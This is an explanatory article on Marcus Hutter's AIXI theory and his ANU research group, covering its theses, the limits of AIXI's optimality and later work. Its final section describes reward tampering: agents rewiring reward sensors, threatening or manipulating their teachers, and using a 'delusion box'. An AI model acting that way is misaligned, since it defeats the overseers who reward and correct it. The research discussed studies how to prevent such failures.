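# Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University: AIXI, universal artificial intelligence and the Canberra research group

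## Hutter, the Canberra group and the move to DeepMind

Marcus Hutter is a physicist and computer scientist who in 2000 proposed AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that learns and acts as well as possible in any world a computer could simulate. From 2006 to 2019 he worked mainly at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, where a succession of students worked out what such an agent could do and where it would fail. The theory of such agents is called universal artificial intelligence. It drew the attention of people who study the risks of AI, partly because it showed that an agent built to maximise a reward may have good reason to seize control of the reward itself.

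Hutter wanted to define intelligence first, whereas most AI researchers pick a task, build a system for it and improve the system. *HomePage of Marcus Hutter* still calls Hutter's method a "mathematical top-down approach to AI", and *Marcus' Artificial Intelligence Page* explains the reasoning. Intelligence has many aspects, including creativity, pattern recognition, planning and language, and a formal definition covering all of them looked very hard to write. But Hutter observed that nearly all of them can be phrased as pursuing a goal or maximising some measure of usefulness, so it is enough to study systems that pursue goals. Hutter and Shane Legg, then a doctoral student, later defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The approach depends heavily on reducing the many aspects of intelligence to a single score, and Hutter offers that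 step without proof, as an observation about "most, if not all" kinds of intelligence.

### Agents, rewards and short programs

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error to gain as much reward as they can. Leike's doctoral thesis from the Canberra group, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes it as a loop. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. In a video game, the observation is the picture on the screen and the reward is the change in the score. The agent has to work out the rules and the aim of the game from its observations and rewards. It also has to decide how often to give up a reward it knows how to get in order to try something new. Trying new things may bring more reward in the long run, but it may also lead into a trap,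 a situation from which the agent can never recover what it has lost.

Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that the next event depends only on the latest observation and action. Hutter's theory allows the next event to depend on the whole history, as it does in most of life.

Games have a built-in score, but in other settings designers have to supply one, and it can only be a proxy for what they want. Hutter wrote that AI systems should aim to be useful to humans, but conceded that, except in special cases, we do not know in advance what a system should maximise or what environment it will operate in.

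To deal with the unknown environment, Hutter used an idea from the mathematics of information. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov measured the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million ones is simple because a very short program prints it. A random string of the same length is complex because no program that prints it is much shorter than the string itself. No algorithm can calculate this length for every object, but ordinary file compression gives a rough upper estimate. In 2006 Hutter launched a €50,000 prize for compressing a 100-megabyte extract of Wikipedia. He reasoned that a compressor has to find regularities in a text, and that finding regularities is a large part of acting intelligently. The prize fund and the file both grew tenfold in 2020.

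In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, had developed a theory of belief based on program length. Suppose a machine prints 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and someone asks what comes next. Infinitely many programs would have printed those six digits. One repeats "01" forever; another repeats it a thousand times and then prints only zeros. Solomonoff's method considers all of them and gives each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. These starting weights form the universal prior. Each new digit eliminates the programs that predicted something else, and their weight is divided among the remaining programs in proportion to the weights those programs already had. The prediction is the weighted vote of the remaining programs. If a computable process generates the digits,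 the predictions quickly become very accurate.

Solomonoff's predictor observes its environment without affecting it. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, compares it to someone predicting the movement of the planets. A chess player's moves, by contrast, change what the player will see next. To cover such cases, Hutter combined Solomonoff's method of prediction with decision theory, which describes how to choose well once the probabilities are known. The resulting agent, AIXI, weighs every computable environment by simplicity, revises the weights as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can run AIXI because it would need infinite computing power. Legg judged in 2008 that the theory had served mainly as a tool for the theoretical study of machine superintelligence, and that no attempt to scale it down had yet produced an algorithm that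 the mainstream adopted.

### Munich, Lugano, Canberra

In *Research Projects of Marcus Hutter*, Hutter names two goals he has held since early youth, a physical "Theory of Everything" and artificial intelligence. He took degrees in physics, up to a doctorate, at Munich's Ludwig Maximilian University and in computer science at the city's Technical University. His doctoral work, from 1993 to 1996, was on the theory of the strong nuclear force. He then spent four years at the medical software company BrainLAB, writing programs for surgical navigation and for calculating radiotherapy doses.

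In 2000 Hutter joined IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano in Switzerland, and set out AIXI in a paper the same year. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Marcus Hutter* records a habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, at the Technical University of Munich in 2003. Its title, "Optimal Sequential Decisions Based on Algorithmic Probability", differs by one word from the subtitle of *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter's full account of the theory, published as a book in 2005.

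Accounts of these years often make mistakes about Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. The first AIXI paper dates from 2000, Hutter hired Legg only in 2003 to investigate the model, and Legg's own thesis credits it to Hutter alone. The Lifeboat Foundation's biographical page *Professor Marcus Hutter* is therefore wrong to say that Hutter, Legg and the IDSIA researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber developed AIXI together in 2002. A more common mistake is to call Legg an ANU graduate. Legg did nearly all the doctoral research at IDSIA, with money from the Swiss National Science Foundation, and the University of Lugano accepted the thesis on 17 June 2008. The confusion probably arises because Hutter, who supervised the doctorate, had moved to Australia by then, so the thesis gives Hutter's address as the Australian National University.

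Hutter moved to Canberra in 2006. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, he became an associate professor at ANU and a senior researcher at NICTA, Australia's national research centre for information technology, and then a full professor in 2011. The foundation's dates for this period fit Hutter's own account.

The Australian National University's course page *Advanced Topics in Artificial Intelligence COMP4620/COMP8620* (2017) warns applicants that many regard the course as one of the hardest in computer science at the university. Hutter lectured on Kolmogorov complexity, Solomonoff's theory and AIXI, with Legg's thesis among the set texts. Students then worked in teams of five to eight to program a scaled-down AIXI, which had to learn games such as noughts and crosses, poker or Pac-Man from reward alone. In practice, anyone who wanted to do a project with Hutter had to excel in the course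 first.

### The theses

The group called itself Intelligent Agents. It was small, and its members' theses lean on one another's results.

Tor Lattimore was an early member of the group. Lattimore's *Theory of general reinforcement learning* divides the problem of a universal agent into how much experience the agent needs and how much computation. Lattimore set the second question aside and constructed some agents that provably no computer could run. Learning is impossible in the most general settings, but some form of it usually remains possible if the class of possible environments is not too large. A conference biography, *Tor Lattimore*, names Hutter as supervisor and lists posts at the University of Alberta and Indiana University before DeepMind. Lattimore is still at DeepMind in London in 2026. After many years on bandit problems, the simplest case of choosing between known and untried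 options, Lattimore now works on SynthID, a system for marking AI-generated content.

Jan Leike's thesis, dated November 2016, contains the group's most damaging results about AIXI, which show how much its behaviour depends on the choice of starting beliefs. Leike thanked Hutter for developing the theory and for insisting on absolute rigour in the proofs. The acknowledgements also show a tie to the young field of AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had supported workshops that Leike ran, and fellow students had urged Leike to read more of *LessWrong*, a web forum where much of the discussion about AI safety took place. Leike went on to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, then to DeepMind and OpenAI, and joined Anthropic in 2024.

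From Oxford, Leike also supervised John Aslanides's master's thesis by video call, with Hutter as second supervisor. In *AIXIJS* (2016), Aslanides implemented agents that had existed mostly in theory and ran them in a web browser, on mazes with a reward hidden in one square. As far as he knew, nobody had compared such agents experimentally in a non-trivial setting before. One test involved agents that seek knowledge instead of reward. Two of them were designed to seek out whatever they found hardest to predict. They reached a source of pure noise and stayed there, since noise never becomes predictable. A third, which valued an observation only for what it taught about the environment, stopped seeking out the noise and explored the maze. The mazes were tiny, so the experiments illustrate the theory more than they test it. Aslanides joined DeepMind in 2017.

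Tom Everitt, a member of the group in the same years, wrote the thesis most directly about reward. *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) deals with agents whose reward signal goes wrong, including through the agent's own actions. That year Everitt, Gary Lea and Hutter published a review of research on the safety of general AI. Everitt also moved to DeepMind.

Elliot Catt began in July 2018, a year before Hutter left Canberra, and finished in April 2022. Catt's supervisors were Hutter and Joel Veness, lead author of the scaled-down AIXI that the students had to program. In *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Catt (2022) argues that the theory is a "viable and realistic approach" to building general AI, because better and better approximations of AIXI will eventually be practical. This is a bolder position than Legg had taken fourteen years earlier, and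 the chapters support it only in part. In one, Catt and a co-author had a computer check the proofs of many basic facts about Kolmogorov complexity. Another shows that a learning agent loses nothing in the long run if its reward is only ever zero or one. These results make the theory more secure and somewhat easier to apply, but neither measures how close any working system comes to AIXI.

Two further chapters come from papers whose first author is Michael Cohen, who took a master's degree at ANU under Hutter. The *Hutter, Marcus* page of the ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists a 2019 paper by Cohen, Catt and Hutter on an agent that explores thoroughly enough to become optimal in any computable environment. Cohen had moved by the following year, when *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) gave his address as Oxford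 and Hutter's as ANU. He and Hutter continued to collaborate after both had left Canberra.

### After 2019

When Hutter moved to DeepMind in London in 2019, several of his former students were already there, and Legg had co-founded the company. Hutter is now a Senior Staff Researcher at DeepMind and an Honorary Professor in ANU's Research School of Computer Science. ANU's *Intelligent Systems* staff list also lists him as an Honorary Professor.

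Hutter's honorary post does not allow him to rebuild the group. He tells applicants in *Available Jobs and Student Projects* that he can no longer hire at ANU and can co-supervise new doctoral students only in exceptional circumstances. After 2019, the work there was largely finishing projects already under way. The main one was Catt's thesis. A textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, grew out of it, and Hutter published the book with David Quarel and Catt in 2024. In *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, he describes it as suitable for late undergraduates and credits the same Australian Research Council grant that had supported Catt's doctorate.

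More recent work on the theory has come from a looser group of collaborators. For 2025, the computer science bibliography dblp lists a paper Hutter wrote with Cole Wyeth on how a universal agent should value outcomes under ignorance, and two he wrote with Cohen on safer ways of training agents. One of the papers with Cohen was also co-written by Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers to have warned of the technology's dangers. Hutter lectured on the safety of superintelligence at the Australian AI Safety Forum in 2024, and in 2025 he announced an online hub for the field together with a venture called AIXI Labs.

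### Explosions and utopias

Hutter has written for a wider public only occasionally. "Can Intelligence Explode?" (2012) responded to an essay by the philosopher David Chalmers on the singularity, the supposed point at which machines that design better machines send progress out of control. Hutter distinguished growth in speed from growth in intelligence, which the word "explosion" conflates. If a simulated society ran faster and faster, its inhabitants would notice nothing, since their thoughts would speed up at the same rate; only outside observers would see an explosion. The subject was barely respectable then. In 2016, Leike wrote that serious researchers had for decades avoided discussing human-level AI and left it mostly to crackpots, and he named Hutter among the well-known scientists who had begun to change that.

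The second venture is a 2026 book, *Job-Less Utopia*, on the economics of a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do any intellectual work a person can. Its main claim is that AGI and robots will eventually make economic output permanently independent of human labour, and that governments can tax the much larger output to pay everyone a basic income.

Borretti, in a review also titled *Job-Less Utopia*, finds most of the economics obvious and the politics weak. Workers once had power over governments and employers because they could strike. The book acknowledges that full automation removes this power, and that a basic income restores people's livelihoods but doesn't give them control over production. It suggests that the threat of revolt might still protect democracy, but concedes that autonomous weapons would erode that threat. Elsewhere it counts labour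 power among citizens' remaining sources of influence, which, as Borretti points out, contradicts its own premise. The objection is strong, because a tax-funded income lasts only as long as someone can make the state keep paying it.

Borretti also complains that an AI wrote nearly every sentence. In the acknowledgements, Hutter credits Anthropic's model Claude as a "most diligent editor", which he says he needed because he is neither an economist nor a native speaker of English. He adds that "No text was taken verbatim without my critical review, revision, and approval." Borretti suspects that Claude did much more than edit, and points to the book's many taxonomies and tables and to the far more readable English of Hutter's 2005 book. Borretti treats Claude as the author for the rest of the review.

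## AIXI: its definition, its optimality and its limits

The whole definition of AIXI fits on one line. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines the action that the agent takes at step *k* of a life of *m* steps. In slightly shorter notation than Hutter's, it is

$$\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t\Big)\sum_{q\in Q}2^{-|q|}$$

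Here *a* stands for an action, *r* for a reward, and *e* for the observation and reward of one step together. *Q* is a set of programs for a universal computer *U*, a machine that can run any program. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out, starting at the right.

The last sum runs over the programs *q* in *Q*. Each program is a possible environment, which outputs observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. *Q* contains only the programs whose output matches everything the agent has seen so far, followed by the particular future being considered. Each program adds its weight under the universal prior, which is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. The total is the weight of that future, and the large bracket contains the reward the agent would collect in it.

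The alternating maximums and sums turn these weighted futures into a plan. At the last step the agent would take the action with the highest average reward. From that it can work out the average value of each action one step earlier, and so on back to the present. A chess program searches in a similar way, but it assumes the opponent's best reply to every move, while AIXI averages over the environment's replies. Chance needs no special treatment, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a weighted mixture of deterministic ones.

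Suppose that only two programs fit the history. Under a 3-bit program, action A yields a reward of 1 and action B yields 0; under a 5-bit program, the rewards are reversed. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, and dividing each by the sum gives 0.8 and 0.2. The expected reward is therefore 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so AIXI chooses A. If A then yields 0, the 3-bit program no longer matches the history, so all the weight passes to the 5-bit program and AIXI switches to B.

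In the full theory, some programs still fit the data after any surprising observation. One of them might be a 9-bit program under which A fails only this once. It would have a sixteenth of the 5-bit program's weight, or about 0.06 against 0.94, so AIXI would still switch.

Planning over a lifetime also makes AIXI explore, without a separate instruction to do so. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.5, while action B either always gives 1 (probability 0.2) or always gives 0. With one step left, the agent takes A. With ten steps left, taking A throughout yields 5. Trying B first yields 10 if B is good and 4.5 if it is not, since the agent can switch to A after one step. The average is 5.6, so the agent tries B.

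### The sense in which AIXI is optimal

Legg and Hutter turned the same kind of average into a measure of intelligence. A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's action after every possible history, and the intelligence of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi}$$

where *V* is the reward the policy can expect in environment ν, and *w* is the weight of that environment under the universal prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a version that discounts later rewards and scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. No policy scores exactly 0 or 1. The sum includes a "heaven" that always pays 1 and a "hell" that never pays anything, whatever the agent does.

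AIXI gets the highest possible score because it is defined to maximise this sum. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged under the prior, though some agents can earn more in particular environments. In the first example, an agent that always took B would beat AIXI if the 5-bit program were the true world. AIXI does better on average only because the prior gives the 3-bit world four times as much weight.

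Hutter had made stronger claims in 2012, when he called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem and expected it to learn any learnable task, probably better than any other unbiased agent. He based these claims partly on AIXI's Pareto optimality, which means that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one.

Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property, so it does not distinguish good policies from bad ones. Any policy and any rival choose differently at some point. Some computable environment leads both to that point, then gives a reward of 1 at every step after the first policy's choice and 0 at every step after any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it cannot be better overall in the required sense.

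### Bad priors

The average itself depends on the prior, which depends on the universal computer *U*, because the length of a program depends on the language it is in. The choice of computer hardly matters for Solomonoff's predictor. Any universal computer can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed size, so changing the computer adds at most a constant number of errors. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no such guarantee. Unlike a predictor, which finds out the right answer whatever it guessed, an agent sees only the results of the actions it took.

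Their main example is the dogmatic prior. An agent has a habit that yields a reward of 0.1 per step. Its prior assigns probability 0.95 to a world in which any deviation brings zero reward for ever. The other 0.05 is spread over all computable environments in the usual proportions, so this is still a universal prior. Deviating is worth nothing in the dogmatic world and at most 1 in the others, so its expected value is at most 0.05. Keeping the habit is worth 0.1, so the agent keeps it.

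The agent also never learns that it is wrong, because as long as it keeps the habit, the dogmatic world behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of environments. Every observation fits both equally well, so the weights stay at 0.95 and 0.05. Some other action might have given a reward of 1 at every step, and the agent would never find out. It expects to lose all future reward if it experiments, whereas a failed experiment in the ten-step example above lost it only one step's reward.

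Leike and Hutter proved that such a prior exists for every computable policy. The agent follows the policy unless the reward it expects from doing so falls close to zero. In one of their examples, an agent predicting a sequence of bits sticks to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. An agent that looks only one step ahead avoids this problem because it ignores the later losses that the prior predicts for deviating.

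Leike and Hutter concede that these priors are contrived, but they found no satisfactory rule for excluding them. One rule could require that the computer behind the prior and some standard computer each be able to imitate the other with a short program. But in the example, the dogmatic computer needs only about five extra bits to imitate the standard one. The standard computer needs a long program to imitate the dogmatic one only if the habit or the standard computer is complicated. The rule also assumes that someone has already chosen the standard computer.

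The intelligence measure also depends on the choice of prior. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure built with an ordinary prior. An ordinary AIXI can score close to 0 on a measure built with a rigged prior, while other agents score close to 1. For a suitable prior, even the policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

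Their 2015 result refutes the idea that AIXI is the best agent in some sense independent of the prior. It doesn't show that a prior based on an everyday programming language would make an agent dogmatic. Genewein and colleagues note that many regard the choice of computer as irrelevant in the limit, because translating a program from one computer to another adds at most a fixed length, but they concede that the choice may matter in practice. That argument applies to predictions, however, while the 2015 result is about actions.

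### A weaker guarantee from Thompson sampling

A different agent can escape a bad prior. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) adapts a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing among options with unknown payoffs. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights. It acts as if that environment were the true one for long enough to cover most of the future reward it cares about, then draws again with updated weights. In the dogmatic example, about one draw in twenty picks an environment outside the dogma, so the agent soon breaks the habit.

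Leike and colleagues proved that in every environment in the agent's class, the expected gap between the agent's prospects and the best prospects available from its current position shrinks to zero. If the dogma is true, an agent that breaks the habit ends up in hell, where all actions are equally bad and therefore equally optimal. Leike and colleagues say this kind of optimality should be taken with "a grain of salt", because it gives the agent no reason to avoid traps and even requires it to explore them in case they hide something valuable.

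They also proved that the average reward lost per step tends to zero, but only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Neither theorem bounds how long convergence takes. The agent may keep making serious mistakes for ever, as long as they become less and less likely.

Exploration can lose a lot of reward even without traps. In an example with 101 levers, the first gives a reward of 0.99, one unknown lever among the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. An agent that maximises its expected reward, as AIXI does, keeps pulling the first lever and loses 1 point over 100 turns compared with always pulling the best one. The Thompson sampler searches for the best lever and loses about 50.

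### What a computer can approximate

No computer can run AIXI, whichever universal computer defines its prior. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015). Suppose some program did compute AIXI's actions. Then an environment could run this program, give a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program would do, and give a reward of 1 for ever once the agent does anything else. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight *w* in the prior. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour, so in this environment its expected reward falls towards 0 and eventually below *w*. But deviating has an expected reward of at least *w*, because it yields a reward of 1 in an environment with at least that much weight. AIXI would therefore be choosing a worse action, which its definition rules out.

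Some things that no computer can calculate exactly are still limit computable, meaning that a program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has. Hutter had described AIXI as limit computable in 2012. Leike and Hutter found that AIXI is not limit computable under the standard definition for an unlimited future, for two reasons. First, two actions may have exactly the same value, and no finite calculation can in general confirm a tie. Second, the standard definition counts only the rewards in futures that never end, and no finite calculation can confirm that a future never ends.

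Both problems can be fixed. The agent can accept an action within a small margin of the best, and it can count all the rewards it collects, even if the environment later ends. With these changes AIXI becomes limit computable. This is not much help to an engineer, because the guesses come without any estimate of how wrong they are.

Practical versions have to give up far more. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller class of predictors borrowed from data compression, and exhaustive planning with a selective search through possible futures, a technique that had worked well in computer Go. Their agent, the scaled-down AIXI that Hutter's students had to program, learned its games by trial and error without knowing the rules. Hutter wrote at the time that it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm learned hundreds of 1980s arcade games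 this way, and thought a variant of this agent might do it.

Leike reports that DeepMind's deep Q-network, a single algorithm combining reinforcement learning with a neural network, soon reached 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 Atari games. It learned the value of actions directly and had no model of the environment to plan with, so it was not an approximation of AIXI.

### Agents inside the world

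AIXI considers every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable. A world that contains AIXI is therefore outside the set it considers. As a result, AIXI cannot represent itself as part of its environment, or correctly represent a second AIXI it interacts with.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which Hutter co-wrote, replaces environments with "universes" that include the agent. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations and rewards, and learns from all three. Its predictions are sure to become accurate if the true universe is among its hypotheses, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when two agents reason about each other, because each agent's hypotheses have to include the other agent and all of that agent's hypotheses.

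The paper solves this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. It avoids paradoxes by answering at random when giving any definite answer would make that answer false. Leike had already used such an oracle in his thesis to build a limit-computable set of hypotheses for agents that must predict one another.

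Embedded agents sometimes behave differently from ordinary ones. Suppose two identical copies of an agent play a game in which each can cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other copy does, so under classical game theory both defect and get 1 each. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other copy's choice. If it thinks the copy will choose as it does with probability *p*, its expected score is 3*p* for cooperating and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) for defecting, so it cooperates whenever *p* is greater than 5/7.

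Philosophers disagree about whether a choice should count as evidence in this way, since it doesn't cause the other copy to do anything. Meulemans and colleagues defend the reasoning partly by arguing that a universe that uses similar programs for two agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs, and so has a higher universal prior probability. They also prove that their agents act nearly optimally given the agents' own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agents never try, so the result doesn't remove the danger of a bad prior.

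### Does the theory describe present AI?

Genewein and colleagues concede that universal AI theory has arguably not been the main force behind modern AI, but they argue that large language models may be approximating part of the theory. In the first stage of training, known as pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large part of the internet. Training minimises log loss, the number of bits the text would take up if one compressed it using the model's predictions. A word that the model gave a probability of one half takes one bit, and a word it gave one quarter takes two.

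A better predictor is a better compressor, and Solomonoff's predictor is the ideal case. On this view, pretraining approximates universal compression with limited resources, and the approximation improves with scale. Following AIXI, one would then add planning and decision-making to get an agent.

The authors call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". The arguments assume a flexible enough model and a powerful enough training method. It is unclear whether the tools that developers now build around models amount to the planning AIXI requires, and how much decision-making models learn from reinforcement learning. Current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning.

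The argument gives a reason to think that there is no known theoretical barrier, which is much weaker than showing that today's systems resemble AIXI. Good prediction also doesn't guarantee good action. The agent with the dogmatic prior learns to predict the results of its own habit accurately but still acts badly.

A more basic mismatch was that AIXI and the other universal agents with proofs of optimality all used a model of the environment, whereas much practical reinforcement learning, including the deep Q-network, does not. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe AIQI, the first universal agent without such a model. For each available action, AIQI predicts the total reward over a fixed number of coming steps. It uses a weighted mixture of predictors, as AIXI uses a weighted mixture of environments. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally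 acts at random. The agent learns the true total only after those steps have passed, so Kim and Lee enter past totals into its record only at intervals long enough for each total to be known before the next prediction.

They proved that, for any margin, AIQI can be set up so that it eventually comes within that margin of optimal behaviour and stays there. If each step's reward counts for 90% of the one before, a margin of 0.1 requires AIQI to act at random no more than once in a thousand steps. AIXI has no such guarantee. Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that an agent that never acts at random cannot be guaranteed to get even within a quarter of the optimum in every environment.

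AIQI has its own weaknesses. It needs a grain of truth, meaning that its predictors must include the correct one for its own behaviour, and the known way to ensure this is again a reflective oracle. Kim and Lee also show that it can fail when it learns from a record of another agent's actions. It then learns how well each action turned out given what the other agent did next, which may be a poor guide to what AIQI could achieve. If a beginner always lost after playing a certain chess opening, the records make that opening look bad even for a player who could win with it. This seriously limits any comparison with present systems, which learn first from records of human behaviour. AIXI models the environment separately from the agent acting in it, and it learns to act optimally from such records whenever any agent can.

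## Why a reward-maximising agent would tamper with its reward

All the AIXI results above measure success by the reward the agent receives. AIXI's formula adds up whatever numbers arrive, whether the agent got them by doing its task or by rewiring the device that sends them. A good enough planner will therefore rewire the device if doing so yields more reward.

Researchers use several overlapping names for this kind of failure. The broadest is *reward corruption*, which means any gap between the observed reward (the number the agent receives) and the true reward (the number its designers would have wanted it to receive). The agent need not have caused the gap. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. The agent earned a high score by circling endlessly in a lagoon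 and hitting the same targets, but it lost every race. It had not tampered with the scoring, which was simply a poor measure of what the designers wanted.

*Reward tampering* is any interference by the agent with the process that determines its reward. A robot that threatens its teacher until the teacher gives it full marks is tampering, even though its sensors work correctly and the marks come from the teacher.

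*Wireheading* is a narrower kind of tampering, in which the agent takes over its own reward signal or sensors and gets maximum reward without doing the task. A chess program wireheads if it alters its sensor to report a win whatever happens on the board. Older papers also call this self-delusion or reward hacking, though "reward hacking" now more often refers to cases like the boat race.

### From Hutter's book to the delusion box

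Hutter raised the problem on pages 238 and 239 of his 2005 book, before he moved to Canberra. He expected sufficiently intelligent agents to manipulate or threaten the people who reward them, and regarded this as a social problem that any successful AI would cause. AIXI might hack into its reward feedback directly if it had nobody to manipulate. But Hutter thought it would probably resist, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long term. He compared this to how most people avoid hard drugs. In 2012, he listed manipulating or threatening the teacher among the behaviours to consider if someone let a robot with an AIXI brain loose in society.

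The comparison with drugs has a weakness. AIXI values survival only because a longer life brings more reward. If it can hijack the reward signal and still look after itself, survival gives it no reason to abstain.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) makes this point with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At every step the agent acts on the world and also gives the box a program, which can change what the agent is about to observe. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. An agent that maximises reward will program it to show a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. Unlike a drug user, the agent can still reason and receive other information about the world.

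The agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Suppose that honest work earns 0.5 per step on average, and that the agent assigns probability *p* to the box existing. Using the box is worth at least *p*, while ignoring it is worth at most 0.5*p* + (1 − *p*), which assumes full reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once *p* exceeds two thirds. If honest work earns 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91, so an agent that is already doing well needs stronger evidence before it cheats.

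Ring and Orseau argued that some agents with goals other than reward would also use the box. An agent whose goal is to see certain observations will have the box display them, and an agent that tries to predict its observations will have the box produce something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to leave the box alone, since the box's output teaches it nothing about the world outside. They called their conclusions "statements" supported by "arguments", because they could not prove all of them rigorously.

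Ring and Orseau developed the delusion box outside Canberra. Ring worked at IDSIA, where Hutter had worked before moving to Canberra, and Orseau worked in Paris. The Canberra group contributed some years later, when Everitt and Hutter began to turn the problem into definitions and theorems.

### An agent that plays chess

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter consider a chess-playing agent that gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. If it wins 60% of its games and loses the rest, its expected reward from honest play is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it can alter its sensor to report a win every time, it gets 1 for certain, so a reward maximiser alters the sensor. Even an agent that wins 99% of its games would gain by doing this, because its expected reward from honest play is only 0.98.

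The alteration might also fail. If a failed attempt makes the agent lose the game, tampering is the better choice whenever its chance of success is higher than the chance of winning honestly, which is 0.6 here. A less capable agent plays honestly because it hasn't thought of altering the sensor or doesn't know how. The problem is therefore hard to find by testing, since good behaviour in a weak agent doesn't show how a stronger one would behave.

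Everitt and Hutter contrast this with an agent that values the position on the board, an approach Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012. This agent values a won position at 1, a lost one at −1 and an unfinished one at 0. Altering the sensor leaves the game unfinished and is therefore worth 0. Playing is worth 0.2, so the agent plays. It can predict that the altered sensor would report a win, but it doesn't use that report to calculate value.

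Everitt and Hutter compare the difference to the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives people any pleasant experience they like but cuts them off from real life. The reward maximiser would enter the machine, but the agent that values the board would not.

Somebody has to write down what the agent should value, which is easy for chess but very hard for a goal such as making people happy. The agent also has to apply this definition to its internal model of the world, which its designers may be unable to read if the agent is a neural network. Everitt and Hutter's proposal, value reinforcement learning, is meant to let the agent learn the definition from rewards without giving it a reason to falsify them.

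### What an agent can learn from corrupt rewards

In the 2017 paper on corrupted rewards, Everitt and colleagues at ANU and DeepMind, including Orseau and Legg, ask how well any agent can do if it cannot be sure that the reward it sees is the true one. In their model, the world has a finite number of states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function turns the true reward into the reward the agent observes. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew everything about the world from the start.

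Their first theorem shows that no agent can get its worst-case regret below half that of the worst possible agent if any pattern of true rewards and any pattern of corruption is possible.

The proof pairs each world with an opposite one. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Both readings are correct in one world, but in the other the shower is truly worth 0 and the kitchen 1, and corruption reverses both readings. The robot sees the same numbers in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it spends 70% of its time in the shower, it earns an average of 0.7 in one world and 0.3 in the other. The two averages always add up to 1, so no strategy can guarantee more than 0.5. More experience doesn't help, because every observation fits both worlds equally well.

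Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier by limiting the number of corrupt states, ruling out traps, letting the agent stay in any state and making high rewards common. An agent that maximises observed reward can still lose nearly all the available true reward, because the highest observed reward may come from a corrupt state.

An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward can also lose a lot of reward. After exploring, it settles on the state that its evidence favours. But the same observations could come from a world where that state is nearly worthless, and two corrupt states are enough to make this possible. With 100 risky states, the agent can lose 0.99 of a possible 1 in reward per step.

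One remedy is to give the agent better data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it gets no evidence that a corrupt state's high reward is false. Everitt and colleagues propose "decoupled" learning, in which the agent can also learn about a state from other states. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen how valuable showering is.

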